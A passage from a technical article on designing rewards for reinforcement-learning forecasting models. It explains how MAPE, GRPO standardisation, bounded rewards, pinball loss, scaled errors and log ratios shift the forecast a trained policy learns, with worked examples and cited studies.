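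The low bias returns quickly as the horizon grows. With one ice-cream forecast at a time, standardisation leaves the outcome of 50 with its true weight of 40%. If the policy instead forecasts two days with independent weather, and one reward averages both percentage errors, that weight rises to just over 50% for a narrow policy with equal spread on both days. This is enough to pull both forecasts down to 50. With many days, the weight approaches the 64% it has under plain MAPE. If all the days in a window are slow or busy together, the factor they share still cancels, and only the differences within the window distort the forecast.

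Time-R1 averages up to 96 values in one reward, so its disappointing result with MAPE is weak evidence about single-value forecasts. *TimeRFT* (2026) computes a separate advantage for each block of a forecast but takes the mean and standard deviation over all the blocks together, so different MAPE denominators would still affect the advantages. Normalising each period separately across the group would make the denominators cancel again.

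Adding other reward terms can also prevent the factor of 1/|*y*| from cancelling. A fixed format penalty doesn't contain this factor, so its importance relative to the percentage error changes with the actual value. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before combining them, which would let the factor cancel within the percentage term. Standardisation also keeps the ranking of the answers, so an unreadable answer can still score higher than a poor forecast.

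A team can check its own system by computing the advantages for some logged groups of forecasts twice, once with negative MAPE as the reward and once with negative absolute error. If the two sets of advantages differ, the actual values still affect the weighting.

### What the division does to probability forecasts

In mathematics training, dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how much each question counts. For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO weights an improvement by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's success rate. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the best model is still one that solves every problem. No forecast of an uncertain event is right every time, so changing the weights of the outcomes can change which forecast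 is best.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this by training models to give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is highest on average when the model gives the true probability. Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. With standard GRPO, the model learned to answer 1%, the lowest probability available, for every category with a rate below one half, and 99%, the highest, for every category above it. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division by the group's standard deviation.

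They then trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without. Accuracy was nearly the same, 67% with it and 68% without, because accuracy depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below one half.

A small calculation shows how the division causes this. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a group contains forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90%. Averaging each forecast's advantage over the two outcomes gives:

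| Forecast | Mean subtracted only | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| 80% | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 90% | −0.09 | +0.44 |

When the event does not happen, the rewards are far apart, because a forecast of 90% is punished much more than one of 70%. The division gives the rewards the same spread whether or not the event happens. Relative to the group's mean, it roughly doubles the penalty for a forecast of 90%, from 0.60 to 1.32, but increases the gain when the event happens about tenfold, from 0.12 to 1.20. The gain also comes more often, so the overconfident forecast earns more than the group's mean on average.

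Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. Their agent, AlphaBet, is a language model that searches a news archive and gives probabilities for events such as policy decisions. Let *q*(*k*) be the true probability of outcome *k* given the evidence, and σ<sub>*k*</sub> the standard deviation of the policy's rewards if *k* happens. Their Proposition 2 states that, for large groups, standardised updates favour reporting

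$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+c)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+c)}$$

instead of *q*(*k*). The two are equal only if the rewards are equally spread out for every outcome. Otherwise the target can be too confident, not confident enough, or shifted between outcomes. The result describes one update with fixed evidence, and the target moves as the policy changes, so it does not predict where a full training run will end.

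They also trained the model with and without the division and compared Brier scores, which add up the squared errors of the probabilities and run from 0 (perfect) to 2. When the training reward was based on the Brier score, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. When the reward was based on the logarithm, it scored 0.779 and 0.687. Roughly half of the first difference comes from unusable answers, which were scored as 2. There were 121 of these among 3,188 forecasts with the division and three without it. The second comparison is cleaner because the counts were similar, at 10 with the division and 13 without it. Differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and in these runs the division made the probabilities too extreme.

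### One division, opposite effects

The formula from AlphaBet also explains why dividing by the standard deviation can help with MAPE. For a narrow policy, the standard deviation of the percentage errors is about *s*/*y*, so dividing by it multiplies the weight of each outcome by *y*, which cancels the factor of 1/*y* introduced by the reward. A proper scoring rule, whose expected value is best when the forecast gives the true probabilities, already weights outcomes correctly, so the division has no error to correct.

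A designer who wants the median should still use absolute error instead of relying on this cancellation. The two rewards give identical advantages under standard GRPO with single-value forecasts, but absolute error still favours the median if someone turns off division by the standard deviation or extends the forecast to a week. A supplier whose fines are proportional to percentage errors should subtract only the group mean, because standard GRPO would train its policy towards the wrong forecast.

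Turning off the division by the group's standard deviation needs testing too. Hugging Face warns that the size of the updates then depends directly on the scale of the rewards. With negative MAPE, this means that small actuals regain their influence. *GDPO* reports an experiment that trained a small language model to use software tools, with one reward for correct answers and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the right format with standard GRPO, and none did without the division.

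## Bounding and reshaping the reward

A designer can also limit the influence of small actuals in the reward itself, for instance by capping the percentage error at 100%, so that no forecast earns less than −1. In the solar farm example, the cap reduces the dusk hour's error from 9,900% to 100%, and the average over the ten hours falls from 999% to 19%.

Truncation also keeps the expected error finite for every distribution, and rare zeros no longer pull the forecast down to zero. When 1% of actuals are zero and the rest are 100, a constant forecast of 100 has an expected truncated error of 1%, compared with 99% for a constant forecast of zero. A forecast of zero is also no longer safe, because it earns the lowest possible reward on every positive actual. The code still has to define the error when the forecast and the actual are both zero, because 0/0 is undefined.

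### Common forms

*E* is the percentage error as a fraction, so *E* = 1 means 100%. The table shows the values of five bounded rewards for a small, a large and a very large error.

| Form | Reward | *E* = 0.1 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | −min(*E*, 1) | −0.10 | −1 | −1 |
| Exponential | exp(−*E*) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Reciprocal | 1/(1 + *E*) | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
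| Sigmoid | 2/(1 + exp(2*E*)) | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| Tolerance band of 20% | max(0, 1 − *E*/0.2) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying *E* by a constant *k* inside any of these formulas makes the reward stricter. Two other forms, quantiles and ranks, score an error by comparing it with other errors.

When a forecast covers several periods, the designer can bound each error before averaging or bound the average. For the solar farm, a reward that truncates the average is −1 even if all nine daylight forecasts are perfect. If the reward truncates each hour's error first, perfecting those nine forecasts raises it from −0.19 to −0.10.

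### How a bound moves the best forecast

Under plain MAPE, each possible actual *y* pulls the forecast towards itself with a force of *p*(*y*)/*y*, however far away the forecast is. If the reward is some other function *g* of the percentage error, the force becomes

$$\frac{p(y)}{y}\,\big|g'(E)\big|$$

where *g*′ is the slope of that function. Bounded rewards flatten out as the error grows, so distant outcomes pull weakly or not at all. The best forecast then moves towards a region where many likely outcomes lie close together.

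The best forecast for a fair die is 2 under plain MAPE. Under the first three bounded rewards it is 3:

| Forecast | Expected truncated APE | Expected exp(−APE) | Expected 1/(1 + APE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.579 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.626 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.633 | 0.697 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.612 | 0.681 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.563 | 0.643 |
| 6 | 62% | 0.489 | 0.583 |

Under plain MAPE, when the forecast is between 2 and 3, faces 1 and 2 pull it down with forces proportional to 1 and 1/2, and the other four faces pull it up with a total of 0.95. Truncation removes the pull of face 1, because any forecast above 2 is more than 100% too high for a roll of 1. The downward force falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the forecast rises to 3.

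A strict bound can even produce forecasts that are too high. Suppose the policy forecasts the roll of a fair die, and the reward is 1 for an error below 25% and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 4.75 earns the reward on rolls of 4, 5 and 6, which is half the time, while no forecast below 4.5 earns it on more than two faces. Large actuals are easier to hit because the 25% margin covers a wider range around them. The best forecast under the reward exp(−10 × APE) is also too high, at 5.

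For a continuous quantity and a narrow percentage tolerance δ, a forecast *f* earns the reward if the actual value falls in a range about 2δ*f* wide. This happens with probability roughly 2δ*f* × *p*(*f*), so the best forecast is the value where *f* × *p*(*f*) peaks. For a lognormal quantity, this is the median. If the tolerance is a fixed number of units instead, the range has the same width everywhere, and the best forecast is the peak of *p*(*f*). For a lognormal, this is the mode, exp(μ − σ²), which is also the MAPE-optimal forecast. Replacing negative MAPE with a reward for landing within a few units would therefore leave lognormal forecasts just as low.

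Truncation at 100% has a milder effect. The table gives the best forecast for a lognormal quantity as a fraction of its mean.

| σ | Plain MAPE, or a narrow band in units | APE truncated at 100% | Narrow percentage band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

At σ = 0.2, errors above 100% are so rare that truncation changes almost nothing, and the best forecast stays 6% below the mean. At σ = 1, truncation nearly doubles the best forecast, but it is still less than half the mean. A designer who adds a bound only to stabilise training should expect some under-forecasting to remain.

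### Very bad forecasts

Where truncation makes the reward flat, the policy gets no signal about which way to move. In the earlier example, demand is equally likely to be 50 units (a slow day) or 200 (a busy day), and a Gaussian policy starts with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 10. Training on plain negative MAPE moves the mean down towards 50. With truncation, nearly every sampled forecast is more than double the slow day's actual and earns −1, so slow days have almost no effect on the updates. Busy days still push the mean up, and it rises to about 200. The expected reward there is about −0.5, worse than the −0.375 at 50.

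Plain MAPE has no such trap, because its expected error is convex in the forecast. Truncation creates a hill in the expected error between 50 and 200, and which side the policy ends on depends on where it starts. A smooth bound shifts the hill but doesn't remove it. With exp(−APE), a narrow policy that starts below about 135 moves down to 50, where the expected reward is 0.74, and one that starts higher moves up to 200, where it is 0.52. A supervised model that already forecasts reasonably well is therefore a safer starting point for a bounded reward than an untrained policy.

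Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes these results again. With a smooth bound such as exp(−APE), standard GRPO moves a narrow policy towards the ordinary median, as it does with the unbounded reward. Outcomes beyond a hard cut-off still do not affect the policy, because when every forecast in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero.

### Reciprocal and sigmoid rewards in practice

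REATS, the language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to weight existing forecasts, uses a reciprocal reward. For each case, the code works out with hindsight which weights would have given the lowest squared error. It then measures the gap *d* between the model's squared error and that minimum, and the main part of the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{1+20\,d}$$

The reward is 1 at a gap of zero and 0.5 at a gap of 0.05. Its slope is 20 at a gap of zero and falls to about 0.17 at a gap of 0.5, but never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues also considered a linear reward that reaches zero at a gap of 0.5, and an exponential one with a slope of about 0.07 there. They chose the constant 20 so that the reward separates good answers from very good ones but stays above zero for poor answers.

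They argue that the bound helps when a group contains answers of mixed quality. In their example of five errors from 0.001 to 2, the reciprocal reward widens the gap between the best two standardised advantages from 0.012 to 0.379. The benefit is much smaller when the errors span a narrow range. With errors of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the gap is 1.22 without the reciprocal and 1.25 with it. The bound therefore matters most early in training or when occasional answers are very poor.

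Zhang and colleagues compared the two rewards under standard GRPO on three data sets. The reciprocal reward lowered the squared error from 0.1753 to 0.1587 for exchange rates, from 0.1503 to 0.1463 for electricity and from 0.0167 to 0.0061 for weather. Standard GRPO with the reciprocal reward also beat four modified versions of GRPO that used the unbounded reward. This is good evidence that a bound can help a real forecasting agent, although the reward used squared error and the agent could only mix existing forecasts. The squared and absolute errors in the paper don't show whether the bound moved the forecasts up or down.

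Time-R1's accuracy reward uses a sigmoid. Zhou and colleagues normalise the forecast and the actual series, compute the mean squared error (MSE) between them and convert it to

$$r = \frac{2}{1+e^{\,2\,\mathrm{MSE}}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0.54 for an MSE of 0.5 and 0.04 for an MSE of 2. When they removed this term and kept the rest of the reward, the test MSE rose from 5.9 to 10.1 on hourly data from electricity transformers and from 1,354 to 2,749 on wind data. The model clearly needed a direct measure of accuracy. The experiment does not show that it needed a bounded one, because no run used the plain negative MSE.

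The paper does not specify whether MAPE went through the same sigmoid in the comparison where it did worse than squared and absolute error. If it did, small actual values would have hurt training by flattening the reward. Suppose one of the 96 values in a window is so small that its error is 50,000%. That error adds 5.2 to the average, and the sigmoid turns that into a reward of about 0.00006, even if the other 95 forecasts are perfect. Bounding each value's error before averaging would have avoided this.

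### Tolerance bands for subway delays

The fullest comparison of bounded and unbounded rewards comes from *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* Its language models read service alerts from New York's transit authority and forecast how many minutes each disruption will last. The data cover 21,092 incidents since April 2020. The median duration is 13 minutes, but a minority of very long incidents pulls the mean up to 42.6.

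The researchers tested three rewards, where *e* is the absolute error in minutes and δ the tolerance. One was minus the absolute error. Another was binary, worth 1 if *e* was below δ and 0 otherwise. The third, which they call shaped, gave partial credit inside the band:

$$r = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\left(\frac{e}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

With α = 1 the credit falls linearly, and as α grows the reward approaches the binary one. An unreadable answer earned 0 under both bounded rewards, so it could score the same as a very poor forecast but never higher.

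The main comparison used a seven-billion-parameter model, a tolerance of 30 minutes and α = 1. With the shaped reward, 43.1% of forecasts were within five minutes of the actual duration, 63.7% were within ten, and the mean absolute error was 38.5 minutes. The table shows the relative change from switching rewards.

| Reward | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
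| Minus the absolute error | −2.9% | −4.1% | +2.3% |
| Binary | −10.6% | −14.0% | +5.4% |

The binary reward did worst, partly because it scores a forecast that is 29 minutes off the same as a perfect one, so training doesn't push the model toward five-minute accuracy. But the model also had 4.3% fewer forecasts within 30 minutes, which the reward directly targeted. The model learns nothing from a group in which every forecast falls within 30 minutes or every forecast misses, and uninformative groups are more common with a binary reward than with partial credit.

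The unbounded reward did almost as well as the shaped one. Training did not collapse, although the researchers had warned that negative absolute error could produce erratic updates and cause a collapse. Group standardisation probably explains this. With eight answers per prompt, no standardised advantage can exceed 2.65, the square root of seven, however large the errors are.

Even the small advantage of the shaped reward is uncertain. It appeared again with another training algorithm and another model. However, the paper twice reports the effect of switching from DAPO, a GRPO variant, to standard GRPO, once as a 2.4% loss of five-minute accuracy and once as a 0.2% gain. Differences of two or three per cent may therefore be variation between runs.

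The study's best model used the shaped reward with a tolerance of ten minutes and α = 2. It put 47.1% of forecasts within five minutes, a relative gain of 35% over the 34.9% achieved by the strongest conventional method, a support vector regression on features of the alert text. But the regression had a lower mean absolute error, 30.9 minutes against 39.9, and conventional regression also put slightly more forecasts within 30 minutes.

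The pull towards the most likely region fits this pattern. A reward with a ten-minute band gives no credit for forecasting that an incident will last hours unless the forecast is also within ten minutes of the actual end. Short incidents are common and their durations are close together, so the model gains the most reward by getting those right. Its mean squared error was 19,443, higher than the 17,631 from forecasting the overall mean for every incident. The study reports no signed errors, so it is an inference that the forecasts were biased low, but a model that was accurate on both short and long incidents could not have had such a large squared error.

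Widening the tolerance band from 10 to 30 minutes lowered the mean absolute error by 2.9% but also lowered the five-minute accuracy by 11.3%. Lowering α from 2 to 0.5 reduced them by 9.2% and 7.4%, respectively. A rider deciding whether to wait on the platform may prefer the tight band, but the regression would better serve a dispatcher who has to find replacement buses for the long incidents.

### When the answer is certain

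A reward based on relative error does not always favour low answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, trained ChartReasoner, a model that takes images as input, to read values off charts that have axes but no number labels. If the relative error *E* is below 2%, the accuracy reward is

$$r = \left(1-\frac{E}{0.02}\right)^2$$

and otherwise it is zero. The 2% limit comes from a test of how closely people read the same kind of chart.

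A bar's height has one correct value, set by the data behind the chart. Dividing the error by that value changes the size of the penalty, but the true value always earns the most because there are no lower possible outcomes to gain weight. The model may still be slightly unsure of its reading of the image. If that uncertainty were 2% and roughly lognormal, the best answer under even plain MAPE would be only about 0.06% below the mean. The paper did not test for low readings, so this conclusion rests on the formula.

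An error of 1% earns a reward of only 0.25, and an error of 2% or more earns nothing, so a model that rarely came within 2% would have little to learn from. The researchers trained on 3,400 questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts but not on others, which makes groups containing both hits and misses more likely. For the larger of their two models, the share of answers within 2% rose from 61.9% after supervised training to 66.0% after reinforcement learning. They did not try another reward, so their results don't show whether the shape of this one caused the gain.

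### Quantiles and ranks

Researchers training agents to choose among forecasting models were early users of rewards that ignore the size of an error. Feng and Zhang rewarded improvements in the chosen model's rank. Their agent chose among four models at a time, so the reward always lay between −3 and +3, however small the electricity load was.

Rewarding improvement in rank weakens the penalty for a bad choice, because a bad choice makes the next improvement larger. Feng and Zhang describe a night on which the agent used the fourth-ranked model at midnight and then earned three points for switching to the best one at 1 a.m. Future rewards counted at 80% of their value, so the switch recovered 2.4 of the three points lost by the poor choice. If the reward were based on the rank itself, switching back would not recover any of the loss.

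In Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Model Combination for Time Series Forecasting*, the agent sets weights for all the available models, and the reward adds two bounded scores. For the first, the code finds which tenth of the models' past errors the new symmetric MAPE falls into, numbered τ = 0 for the smallest errors to 9 for the largest. For the second, it ranks the combined forecast against the *N* separate models, from ρ = 0 for the best position to *N* − 1. The scores are

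$$R_{\text{error}} = 1-\frac{2\tau}{9}, \qquad R_{\text{rank}} = 1-\frac{2\rho}{N-1}$$

and a constant sets the weight of the first relative to the second. Both run from −1 to +1, which makes the reward usable for series of any scale. An enormous error caused by a tiny actual falls into the worst tenth and scores −1, the same as any other error in that tenth.

The two scores make up for each other's weaknesses. The quantile score depends on how hard the case is, so even the best weights may score in the worst tenth on an erratic day. The rank score compares forecasts of the same actual, so a hard day does not by itself lower it. But ranks don't reflect the size of a miss. If one model is off by 1 unit on nine days and by 1,000 on the tenth, and another is off by 2 units every day, the first gets the higher rank-based reward, although its average error is about 50 times as large.

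Fu and colleagues objected that Feng and Zhang's approach has to learn a new table of values for each time window and doesn't use the series. Their own agent later served as a baseline for REATS. When combining four large pretrained forecasting models, its average squared error was 0.160, compared with 0.138 for REATS. With four smaller models, the error was 0.177 for their agent and 0.108 for REATS. The two systems differ in their inputs, learning algorithms and rewards, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of quantiles and ranks. *Rethinking Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* puts the agent inside the forecasting model, where it chooses which inputs a recurrent network uses, which earlier states the network connects to and which outputs count in training.

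## Choosing another error measure for the reward

Bounding the percentage error limits the damage from small actuals, but the formula still favours a forecast that the designer did not deliberately choose. The designer can instead start from the decision the forecast serves, find the number needed for that decision, and pick an error measure whose expected value is lowest at that number.

### From a decision to a number

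Suppose the ice-cream seller loses 3 dollars for every tub that a customer wants and the shop lacks, and 1 dollar for every tub left over. Demand is still 50 tubs on 40% of days, 100 on 30% and 200 on 30%. One more tub in the order saves 3 dollars if demand exceeds the order and wastes 1 dollar if it does not, so adding a tub pays as long as

$$3\,P(y>f) > 1\,P(y\le f)$$

The seller should increase the order whenever it covers demand on fewer than 75% of days. An order of 100 tubs covers demand on only 70% of days, so the seller should order 200.

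| Order | What the number is | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | MAPE-optimal forecast | $180 |
| 100 | Median | $110 |
| 110 | Mean | $108 |
| 200 | 75% quantile | $90 |

The 75% quantile is the lowest value that demand stays at or below at least 75% of the time. In general, the right quantile is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the two unit costs, here 3/(3 + 1). The pinball loss makes a policy forecast that quantile. For a quantile level τ, it is

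$$L_\tau(f,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-f) & \text{if } y\ge f\\ (1-\tau)\,(f-y) & \text{if } y<f\end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.75, the pinball loss is 0.75 for each missing tub and 0.25 for each surplus tub, which is a quarter of the seller's cost in dollars. If the reward is minus the pinball loss, it therefore falls in proportion to what the policy's forecasts cost the seller.

If a finance department adds up forecasts into a budget, it needs means, so the reward should use squared error, because forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error. If a missing unit and a surplus unit cost the same, τ is 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median. When several departments with different costs use one forecast, no single number suits them all, so the policy should output the whole distribution.

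A textbook chapter, *Error measures*, argues that companies earn money from better plans and stock control, not from better forecasts, and suggests simulating the steps that turn a forecast into a decision. Reinforcement learning can use the simulated cost directly as a reward, but that cost can stay the same over a wide range of forecasts. If a lorry holds 100 crates, forecasts of 110 and 190 both lead a planner to hire two lorries, so both get the same reward, which doesn't help the policy tell them apart. An error measure with the right optimum, by contrast, gives the policy a signal at every forecast.

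### The measures side by side

As *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out, the best forecasts under absolute and squared error coincide only if the predictive distribution is symmetric.

In the table, *e* is the absolute error |*f* − *y*|, Σ is the sum over all forecasts in a window, *Q* is the average absolute change from one period to the next in the past data, and *Q*₂ is the average squared change.

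| Measure | Formula | Best forecast | If an actual is zero | Comparable across series | As a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | *e*² | Mean | No problem | No | Suits the mean, though rare large misses dominate |
| Absolute error | *e* | Median | Defined, but zero wins if most actuals are zero | No | Suits the median |
| Error ÷ forecast | *e*/*f* | Above the median | 100% for every positive forecast | Yes | Trains forecasts that are too high |
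| Symmetric MAPE | 2*e*/(*f* + *y*) | Often near the median | 200% for every positive forecast | Yes | Bounded, with an unclear target |
| Error ÷ larger value | *e*/max(*f*, *y*) | Often near the median | 100% for every positive forecast | Yes | Bounded, with an unclear target |
| WAPE | Σ*e*/Σ*y* | Median, if Σ*y* is predictable | Fails only if all actuals are zero | Yes | Becomes MAPE for a single forecast |
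| MASE | *e*/*Q* | Median | As for absolute error | Yes | Suits the median if no *Q* is tiny |
| Squared scaled error | *e*²/*Q*₂ | Mean | No problem | Yes | Suits the mean if no *Q*₂ is tiny |
| Squared log ratio | (ln *f* − ln *y*)² | Geometric mean | Infinite | Yes | Only for values well above zero |
| Pinball loss | τ*e* if too low, (1 − τ)*e* if too high | τ quantile | No problem | After scaling | Suits unequal costs |
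| CRPS | Given below | Whole distribution | No problem | After scaling | Needs a policy that outputs a distribution |

These optima hold only if the algorithm does not divide rewards by each group's standard deviation.

Squared error is very sensitive to single events. In an example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12 units for ten months and the forecast is always 11. If one month's demand jumps from 10 to 20, the mean absolute error rises from 1 to 1.8, but the mean squared error rises from 1 to 9. The mean is the right target partly because it reflects real surges, but the policy will also learn from the jump if it was a typing error.

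### Percentage errors with other denominators

Kolassa and Martin also tried their die on four variants of the percentage error, whose definitions SAS lists. One is truncation at 100%. The other three change the denominator:

| Denominator | Best forecast | Expected error of the best forecast | Expected error of 3.5 (the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual (MAPE) | 2 | 52% | 71% |
| Forecast | 5 | 37% | 43% |
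| Average of the two (symmetric MAPE) | 4 | 46% | 47% |
| Larger of the two | 4 | 34% | 35% |

Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual value biases forecasts upward rather than downward. For a lognormal quantity, the forecast that minimizes the expected error is 13% above the mean when σ = 0.5 and 65% above it when σ = 1. The error also grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. A forecast of 1 for an actual value of 100 has an error of 9,900%. The small forecast inflates the error here, as the small actual value did in the solar farm's dusk hour.

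The symmetric MAPE stays the same when the forecast and the actual are swapped, so a forecast of half the actual and a forecast of double the actual both have an error of 67%. But it penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same number of units, as Goodwin and Lawton pointed out in 1999. *Error measures* repeats their point with an actual of 10: a forecast of 9 has a symmetric error of 10.5%, and a forecast of 11 has one of 9.5%. The difference grows with the size of the miss, so a forecast of 5 has an error of 67% and a forecast of 15 has one of 40%.

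Whether this makes the measure unfair depends on which errors count as equal. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, explain that the symmetric version treats the two extremes alike, since a forecast of zero and an infinitely high forecast both get the maximum error of 200%. But they find it more natural to compare forecasts that are equally far above and below the actual value, and by that standard the measure is asymmetric.

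For a lognormal quantity, the expected symmetric MAPE is lowest when the forecast is the median, because the error depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual and the logarithm of a lognormal quantity is symmetric. For other distributions, the best forecast has no standard name, and there can be two of them. When demand is equally likely to be 50 or 200, forecasts of 50 and 200 both have an expected symmetric error of 60%, while a forecast of 100 has one of 67%. A narrow policy that starts below 100 moves down to 50, and one that starts above 100 moves up to 200. Dividing the error by the larger of the forecast and the actual value causes the same problem.

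When the actual value is zero, both measures give every positive forecast the worst possible score, whether it is 1 or 1,000. *Error measures* considers this little better than ignoring such cases. If the forecast is also zero, the result is 0/0, which reward code may well count as a perfect score. A language model can write exactly "0", so it could get that score whenever the actual value is zero.

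### The log ratio

Tofallis shows that choosing among forecasting methods by MAPE systematically favors those that forecast too low. For example, a model that always forecasts half of the actual value has a MAPE of 50%, while one that always forecasts double has a MAPE of 100%. He proposes instead the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value, which is −0.69 for the first model and +0.69 for the second. In his simulations, where the scatter grows with the size of the quantity, as it does in many sales datasets, the log ratio was far better than MAPE at selecting models.

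Tofallis also proves that a model fitted by least squares on the log ratio predicts the geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average logarithm. Statisticians can analyse this target, and in his view MAPE lacks one that they can. For the ice-cream seller, the geometric mean is 93 tubs and the mean is 110. For a lognormal quantity, the geometric mean equals the median, so the forecast is 12% below the mean at σ = 0.5 and 39% below at σ = 1. This shortfall is smaller than under MAPE, and multiplying the forecast by exp(σ²/2) corrects it if the quantity is lognormal and σ is known.

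Small actuals keep much of their influence under the log ratio. If the solar farm's nine daylight forecasts are each 110 kWh for an actual of 100 kWh, each log ratio is 0.095. If the dusk forecast is 1 kWh for an actual of 0.01 kWh, its log ratio is 4.6. The dusk hour then accounts for 84% of the total absolute log ratio and more than 99% of the total squared log ratio. An actual or forecast of zero makes the measure infinite.

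Adding 1 to both the forecast and the actual value before taking logarithms avoids infinite errors but changes which forecast is best. For an item that sells nothing on 60% of days and 10 units on the rest, the best forecast under the squared version of this error is 1.6 units, while mean sales are 4 units.

### Dividing by a total

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) divides the total absolute error by the total of the actuals. The bakery in the first example had a MAPE of 22.5% and a WAPE of 12.5%. *Error measures* describes WAPE as an average of percentage errors weighted by the actual values. These weights cancel the factor of 1/*y* that makes small actuals dominate MAPE.

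The cancellation depends on how many values the reward covers. For a single forecast, the total of the actuals is the one actual, so WAPE equals the ordinary percentage error. Switching from MAPE to WAPE therefore doesn't change the reward if each forecast is scored separately.

With several values in a window, the denominator still contains the unknown actuals, so quiet windows get more weight than busy ones. Suppose the ice-cream seller's weather is independent from day to day. In a two-day window, the outcome of 50 tubs has 53% of the reweighted probability, so 50 is the best forecast for both days. In a three-day window, its share falls to 48.5%, and the best forecast rises to the ordinary median of 100. If a whole week is usually either rainy or sunny, the total remains unpredictable however long the window is, and the best forecast is still pulled downward.

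Dividing the absolute error by a total from past data avoids giving low outcomes extra weight. The denominator is then the same for every possible outcome, so the best forecast is the median for any window length.

### Scaled errors

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the best-known measure whose denominator comes from past data. Hyndman and Koehler proposed it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006) and considered it the best measure available. The denominator is the average error a naive forecaster would have made in the past by repeating each period's value for the next. If a shop sold 100, 110, 95 and 105 units in successive periods, the changes were 10, 15 and 10, which average 11.7, so a forecast that misses by 7 units has a scaled error of 0.6.

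Davydenko and Fildes (2016) raise two objections to scaled errors in *Forecast Error Measures*. First, if a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, its scaled errors of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, which makes the method look worse than the benchmark. Second, the denominator *Q* can be very small, especially in series with short histories. If a product's sales hardly move during its first few weeks, *Q* is tiny, and the first real change in demand produces an enormous scaled error.

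The second objection matters more for a reward, because a product with a very small *Q* can dominate the updates, as a small actual does under MAPE. But the team knows every *Q* before training starts, so it can raise the smallest ones to a minimum value without changing any product's best forecast.

Davydenko and Fildes recommend averaging the ratios with a geometric mean, so that 0.5 and 2 average to 1. This works well for comparing methods over many forecasts but badly as a reward for a single forecast. The corresponding reward is minus the logarithm of the error, which becomes infinite when the forecast is exactly right. The ice-cream seller's policy would have an infinite expected reward whether it always forecast 50, 100 or 200, so the reward would not favor any of the three.

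Their data show how much results can depend on the error measure. A consumer-goods manufacturer had software forecasts for 412 products, and its experts adjusted many of the forecasts by hand. The table compares the errors before and after the adjustments.

| Measure | Experts raised the forecast | Experts lowered the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 |
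| Geometric average of relative absolute errors | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 |

By the geometric average, the experts improved accuracy both when they raised forecasts and when they lowered them, though much more when they lowered them. By MAPE, raising forecasts made them much less accurate. An agent that corrects another model's forecasts and is rewarded with negative MAPE would likewise be penalized for raising them, and would learn to lower them.

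*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, by contrast, reports a large empirical study that found only small discrepancies between error measures when used to rank forecasting methods. The two findings are compatible because most ready-made methods are built to forecast the mean or the median, so changing the measure seldom reorders them, while a policy trained on a measure can shift its forecasts to minimize it.

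### When most actual values are zero

Absolute error works when demand is zero because it doesn't divide by demand, but the forecast that minimizes it can still be useless. If an item sells nothing on 60% of days and 10 units on the rest, the median is zero, so a constant forecast of zero minimizes the expected absolute error. That error is 4 units, compared with 4.8 for a forecast of 4, the true mean. *Error measures* gives three examples of Poisson-distributed demand, with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units, and in all three the best forecast under absolute error is zero.

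MASE and WAPE with a fixed denominator have the same flaw, because they are absolute errors divided by a constant. Replacing MAPE with MASE to avoid division by zero may still produce a policy that forecasts zero for every slow-selling product. Squared error does not have this problem. In the example, its expected value is lower for a forecast of 4 (24) than for a forecast of zero (40). Dividing squared error by a constant computed from each product's past data makes it comparable across products and keeps the mean as the target.

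When shortages are expensive, the pinball loss also avoids the problem. At τ = 0.75, the best forecast for the same item is 10 units, which covers all the demand on days when there is any.

### Rewards for beating a baseline

An error is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Chen and colleagues mention a published stock-price model with a MAPE of 1.3%, which is less impressive than it sounds because the price moved by about 1.2% on an average day. A reward can include this kind of comparison by scoring each forecast against a baseline forecast of the same value.

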